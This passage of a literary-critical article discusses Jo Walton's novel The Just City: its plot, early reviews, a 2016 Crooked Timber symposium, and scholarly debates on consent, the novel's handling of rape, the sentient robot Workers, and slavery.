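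Costero-Quiroga and Díaz Bourgeal borrow from the political theorist David Johnston a distinction between the consent people give one another and the consent they give a government. The Workers had now given the first kind by agreeing to work. But they could not give the second without citizenship, and only masters had voted on their freedom.

### The Last Debate and the two who stayed

Sokrates brings these complaints together when he debates Athene in front of the city. He says that she never let the children choose their lives, and that the Chamber ignored both the failure of the marriage festivals and the intelligence of the Workers. He adds that children who are not allowed to read the *Republic* have no real say in how the city follows it. He also objects to the site, because a city on a doomed island can do no good to anyone else, and asks how people can live a good life if a goddess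 has to keep stepping in.

Athene loses her temper. She turns Sokrates into a gadfly, the insect Plato's Socrates compares himself to in the *Apology*, and makes all the Workers disappear except Crocus and Sixty-One. The humans will now have to do the work themselves. The masters had voted to free the Workers only a short time before, but the vote did not protect them from Athene, who disposes of them like equipment she had lent to the city.

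Apollo has learned more. One of his last thoughts in the book is advice about other people: "Give them the space to make their own choices." In *Intertextuality, Feminism, and Reinforced Arguments in Thessaly*, Sumana Harihareswara notes that Walton does not simply condemn Apollo for what he did to Daphne, and invites readers to hope that he will redeem himself.

The second book, *The Philosopher Kings*, begins after the city has split into several rival republics. Some people call the original one the City of Workers, "although by then we only had two", as Apollo says in the opening. The republics have to find other ways to get their chores done, and according to Costero-Quiroga and Díaz Bourgeal, some resort to actual slavery. This lends some support to Dihal's view, although other republics manage without slavery.

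At the end of that book, Zeus moves the cities to a distant planet in the twenty-sixth century. *Necessity* takes place there forty years later. According to Kirkus Reviews, the humans now share the planet with self-aware Workers and aliens called the Saeli. Crocus is by now a philosopher and sculptor. In her Strange Horizons review, Alexandra Pierce finds that the chapters he narrates give a more disinterested view of the humans.

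Crocus has also won a place at the top of the city's class system, on terms that the masters wrote before they knew he could think. In Walton's dialogue he points proudly to the gold bee painted on his arm, the mark of his rank, while Sokrates grumbles that classifying people at all is wrongheaded.

Sokrates also keeps pacing over the sand that Crocus is raking. Crocus says such work does no harm, because it leaves his mind free for contemplation. He made his first agreement with the masters when he had few alternatives and they had recently been replacing parts of Workers who refused. Now he has rank, friends and an art, so his willingness to rake is better evidence of a free choice than that agreement was.

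## How the book was received

### The first reviews

Trade reviewers wrote about the novel before it went on sale. In September 2014, Kirkus Reviews found "more thought experiment than plot" in it and summed it up as "novel as study guide". The reviewer liked the invented and mythological characters but complained that Walton barely sketches most of the historical ones and leaves readers to look them up.

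A month later Publishers Weekly called the novel "impressively ambitious" and praised how Walton noticed the gaps between Plato's ideal and messy reality. But it thought she relied "heavily and uncomfortably" on sexual violence to explore consent. It also found the ending abrupt and the gods too simple, especially Athene, whom it considered a straw man for Sokrates to defeat. Michael Cart reviewed the book more favorably in *Booklist* that December, calling it a "remarkable novel of ideas". He thought it might be a little abstruse, but that the plot and characters did not suffer for it.

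The writer Amal El-Mohtar's review for NPR (2015), which appeared two days after publication, was the warmest of these early notices. She found the book "brilliant, compelling, and frankly unputdownable". She was struck by one of its epigraphs, a line from Mary Renault's *The Last of the Wine* in which Socrates warns Plato that if he always takes the steps in threes, one day he will miss a cracked one. El-Mohtar connected this with the "missing stair", a phrase for someone whose bad behaviour a community tolerates while quietly warning newcomers, and she thought the city had several such people.

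None of these three American reviews pays much attention to the robots. Publishers Weekly does not mention the Workers. Kirkus gives them one sentence, about the mounting evidence that they may be sentient. El-Mohtar's review, available in full on WFDD's website, lists them last among the founders' problems. The reviewers may have been avoiding spoilers, although Kirkus gave away the main surprise.

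Two readers in the *Making Light* thread answered the complaint about Athene by explaining her poor showing in the Last Debate. Rymenhild pointed out that Athene joined the children without giving up her powers, let the Neoplatonists flatter her in the library, and never got to know the people who were unhappy with the city, so she was not ready for Sokrates when he spoke for them. Tony Zbaraschuk wondered whether she had lost on purpose, since a god can step out of time to think of the perfect reply.

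Kirkus's complaint about the historical characters is more convincing. Palmer, a Renaissance historian, sees a great deal in Ficino and Ikaros. Whenever Ikaros causes trouble, she thinks that in Florence Ficino would have asked Lorenzo de' Medici to calm him down, and that the Just City has no patron to ask. But she admits that such moments are probably more visible to a historian than to most readers.

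### Heroines who seem too modern

The symposium that Farrell introduced ran on the academic blog Crooked Timber from January 27 to February 10, 2016. Nine contributors wrote about the first two books, and Walton replied to them all at the end. She felt overwhelmed by the task until Ada Palmer suggested writing a dialogue, so in her reply the characters Crocus, Sokrates, Apollo and Maia discuss the essays.

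Holbo's main criticism was that Simmea and, to a lesser extent, Maia think too much like progressive Americans of the twenty-first century. In his example, Simmea's friend Klymene has run away from a wild boar. Pytheas tells her not to feel bad, because she is only a girl, and both Klymene and Simmea are furious. Holbo thought a good Platonist would be calmer. He argued that because Plato's city ranks people by class, though not by sex, Simmea ought to treat the remark as a mistaken hypothesis and debate it.

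A commenter called LizardBreath replied that the girls had every reason to take it personally. They had come from places that treated them badly, the city had told them they were equal, and they could see that their teachers did not fully believe it. Holbo partly conceded, saying the scene might be right on the line.

In the dialogue, Walton has Maia tell Holbo to read *Middlemarch*, Elizabeth Gaskell and Charlotte M. Yonge before calling her too feminist. This is a fair defence, since Victorian women did write about wanting an education and a life of the mind. But Crocus reminds Maia that Holbo was mostly complaining about Simmea, who had spent eleven years in a sexist society and only four in the city. Maia answers that girls like Simmea were the masters' success. When Sokrates asks whether they resemble twenty-first-century women, she says, "So much the better for the twenty-first century!"

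That line is good, but LizardBreath had the better argument, and Palmer's essay supports it. She describes female masters who wanted equality but still slipped into quiet, supporting roles because their societies had trained them to. The habit was weaker in the next generation, so a girl who had learned equality as a child might well be angrier at a slight than the woman who taught her.

Holbo also noticed that no master had read *Harry Potter* or Karl Popper, the philosopher who attacked Plato as an enemy of the open society. Walton told him that modern people wandering about in other worlds seemed to her the usual way to write such a book, and so relatively boring. Neville Morley added that few admirers of Popper would have prayed to live in the *Republic*.

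### The handling of rape

Holbo quoted the Publishers Weekly sentence about sexual violence and disagreed with it, writing, "Heavily and uncomfortably. That's fine." He thought Walton had deliberately set up the theme from the first page, where Apollo puzzles over Daphne.

Schnelbach (2016) gives the fullest defence in *Thinking Through Violence in The Just City and The Philosopher Kings*. She examines the scene in which Ikaros rapes Maia. Maia refuses at length and in two languages, but her body responds, and Ikaros takes this as proof that she enjoyed it. Walton spends little time on the pain or humiliation and instead follows Maia's thoughts as she checks whether any part of her had agreed, decides that none had, and calls her body a "traitor". Schnelbach observes that another novelist would have gone on to tell of Maia's recovery or Ikaros's redemption. In Walton's novel the rape is one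 night in two lives, and the reader can compare it with Apollo's pursuit of Daphne.

Schnelbach and Publishers Weekly both see that Walton uses rape to think about will and consent, but they disagree about whether a novel should. Walton defends her approach through Apollo and Maia, arguing that the alternatives are worse. Apollo says that books usually treat rape either as titillation or as the worst thing that can happen to a woman, after which she will always be a victim. Maia objects that the second treatment leaves everyone only one way to react. She says that what Ikaros did changed her, but that she has known worse, including the day she left a baby to die on a mountain and the year after her father's death.

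Some readers had a different worry. In the comments on Maria Farrell's essay, LizardBreath was puzzled that Apollo, Ikaros and Kebes all seem sincerely confused about what the women want. Morley had also noticed this, and guessed that Walton might be showing how such men's upbringing had taught them not to think about it. A reader called Janet would not accept that excuse for Ikaros, because Maia had screamed and wept and later told him outright that it was rape, and he then had twenty years to ask somebody to explain. None of Walton's four speakers addresses this objection, which is stronger than the one in Publishers Weekly.

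### Philosophers without chores

In *Under the Lemon Tree, Distracted by Chores*, Emrys (2016) asks whether everyday work makes people better philosophers by keeping their ideas grounded, or worse ones by taking up their time. She wrote the essay between feeding a baby and running errands. She suspects that a society lasts only if its leaders can admit mistakes and adapt, and that cooking, parenting or tending sheep may teach them how.

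Emrys, who trained in cognitive psychology, compares the city to an experiment the BBC filmed. The producers shut a couple of dozen young men in a warehouse and divided them into guards and prisoners. They claimed to choose by leadership ability, but the choice was arbitrary. Then the prisoners learned the truth, and an experienced union negotiator joined them. He brought the two sides together and they shared things more fairly, until the new leaders began to build nastier hierarchies and the BBC stopped the experiment. Emrys likens Sokrates to the negotiator. She also wishes an ethics board had reviewed Athene's plans.

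A commenter, Richard M, noticed that Athene and the masters brought construction robots but not dishwashers, ovens or sewing machines, which would have saved labour without raising any question about whether they had minds.

Crocus, a robot, sides with Emrys in the dialogue and offers his own varied tasks as evidence. Apollo defends Plato, who thought that anything except the search for the Good was a distraction, but adds that this is sound advice only if there is one true Good and it works as Plato supposed. Maia is the most impatient with the question. She says that Emrys can choose whether to be a philosopher, while women in her time and Plato's were stuck with the housework whether it improved them or not. Sokrates proposes a compromise: nobody is "forced into the kitchen", but everyone spends some time there. Crocus remarks that this is easier to say when you have technological help.

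### The case for Kebes

Maria Farrell wished the novel had shown more of Kebes's point of view. He is the child who never accepts what the masters did to him, and in the first book he has a good case. Walton later explained that she had in mind the Jesuit saying about having a child until the age of seven, and Plato's plan to start with ten-year-olds, and imagined a boy whom the Jesuits had reached first.

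Kebes also does serious harm. Near the end of the book, an angry Athene pairs him with Simmea at a festival. Schnelbach and several other readers call what follows rape, although in the *Making Light* thread rea quotes Simmea's own words, "It wasn't rape, for I had consented". In *The Philosopher Kings*, Kebes rules a Christian city that tortures heretics. Apollo beats him in a music contest and then skins him alive. Schnelbach explains that Apollo does this because Kebes had passed off George Gershwin's "Summertime" as his own.

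Janet thought that making Kebes, the city's fiercest critic, a monster was unfair to the argument, because readers may conclude that his criticism was worthless. Morley agreed that Kebes gets "a somewhat raw deal". Lydy Nickerson instead saw him as a damaged and selfish boy whom the best education in the world fails to improve, which counts against Plato's theory that ten-year-olds are blank slates.

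Walton's Apollo, who flayed Kebes and is hardly impartial about him, says that Kebes's viewpoint would have been boring. In the standard dystopia, such as *We* or *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, the main character hates the place from the start or discovers that he does, and Kebes would have spent his chapters saying "how much he hated everything". Simmea, Maia and Apollo mostly like the city, so the reader has to work out what is wrong with it. That is a good reason not to let Kebes narrate, but it does not answer Janet, who could have done without his chapters if Walton had made him less vile.

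Brad DeLong wrote in the *Making Light* thread that he had identified with Athene, Ikaros and Kebes, and so had read a much darker book than most people. He found the treatment of Kebes at the end "simply brutal". The others could not see why until Walton suggested that he meant the moment when Sokrates, turned into a gadfly, flies away from Kebes, who had trusted only him, and goes to Simmea and Pytheas.

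### How much the Workers matter

At the start of his course on philosophy and science fiction, Holbo asks his students which works on a long list count as science fiction. Plato's *Republic* scored 0.28, the same as *Teletubbies*. Holbo thinks the students are wrong, because a designed city is a kind of technology, and he welcomed Walton's novel as proof. It helped his case that the robots "mean so little, at least at first". He considers the city the book's real invention. Alexandra Pierce later wrote in Strange Horizons that the first novel is not especially science fictional and focuses on philosophical discussion.

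Morley's complaint was nearly the opposite. He thought the Workers mattered and wanted more of them. Commenting on Holbo's essay, he said that Aristotle's passage about self-working tools, and Marx's sarcastic reply to it, had not "got developed in the novel as much as it might have been", and that most of the robots were gone by the second book. Morley (2016), in *We Philhellenists*, makes the Workers part of his case against the love of all things Greek. He argues that admirers of classical culture have usually ignored its dependence on slavery, and that Athene can found her city only by cheating and bringing in robots. This "simply replicates, rather than replaces, slavery", he writes, since the masters notice the Workers only when they stop performing. He gives the masters some credit, because once Sokrates has shown that the Workers are sentient, only the masters from the Roman era seem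 willing to defend enslaving them.

Other readers thought the first book already did enough with the robots. Maria Farrell called the subplot about the machines' awakening "very deft". In the *Making Light* thread, Nancy Lebovitz thanked Walton for making the robots' situation "serious and fairly central". She said this partly made up for the way the house-elves' servitude drops out of *Harry Potter*.

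The disagreement is partly about how to measure the Workers' importance. They have few scenes and, in this volume, no chapters of their own, so anyone who judges by page space will side with Holbo. But their discovery leads to the vote in the Chamber and gives Sokrates one of his main charges in the Last Debate, and the city could not have existed without their labour. Holbo's qualification "at least at first" allows for this.

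Walton seems to have expected the question. When DeLong quoted the economist Paul Krugman's remark that robots clever enough to provide every service would be hard to tell from slaves, she told him, "You're going to love Necessity." That book, which Crocus partly narrates, was still unpublished. Crocus, the character the critics had noticed least, also narrates her reply to the seminar and reports what they said.

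### Scholars, students and a translation

Academic writers have tended to give the Workers a lot of attention. Costero-Quiroga and Díaz Bourgeal named them in the title of their article, and Dihal discussed them in a history of stories about intelligent machines.

Harloe's article replies to William Bridges, who had argued that students of the humanities have repeatedly justified treating some group as less than human. His examples run from Aristotle on natural slaves to Hegel on Africans. Bridges hoped for a new account of human nature that would include everyone. Harloe doubts this would work, because people often have an interest in keeping an exclusion while denying that it exists. Her example is Walton's masters, humanists who believe they have avoided slavery.

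As an alternative, Harloe suggests reading Bartolomé de las Casas, the Spanish friar who defended the native peoples of the Americas, as saying that a failure to understand others is no evidence against their humanity, and that we should presume it because our own imagination is limited. The masters did the opposite with the Workers, taking their silence to mean that they were not persons. Harloe's article is only a few pages long and uses the novel as an illustration, so it does not consider how far a presumption meant for human beings should extend to machines.

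One reader, Fragano Ledgister, had already noticed another exclusion, asking in the *Making Light* thread how just a city of philosophers could be without Confucius, W. E. B. Du Bois or C. L. R. James. Walton agreed that it was "a Eurocentric book". She explained that the masters were supposed to be people who had read the *Republic* in Greek and prayed to Athene, rather than all the world's philosophers, and that not all of them were white. Ledgister accepted the answer but still felt that something was missing.

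The novel has also been used in teaching. Palmer, who has marked some 300 undergraduate papers on why Plato's city is a stupid idea, values the novel because it takes the same objections further than a student can in a week. Another teacher, who had assigned *The Just City* in a course on utopias and dystopias, commented on the seminar's index page that it was the one book all the students loved.

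A Spanish translation, *La ciudad justa*, was a finalist for the 2022 Premio Ignotus, a Spanish award for science fiction and fantasy.
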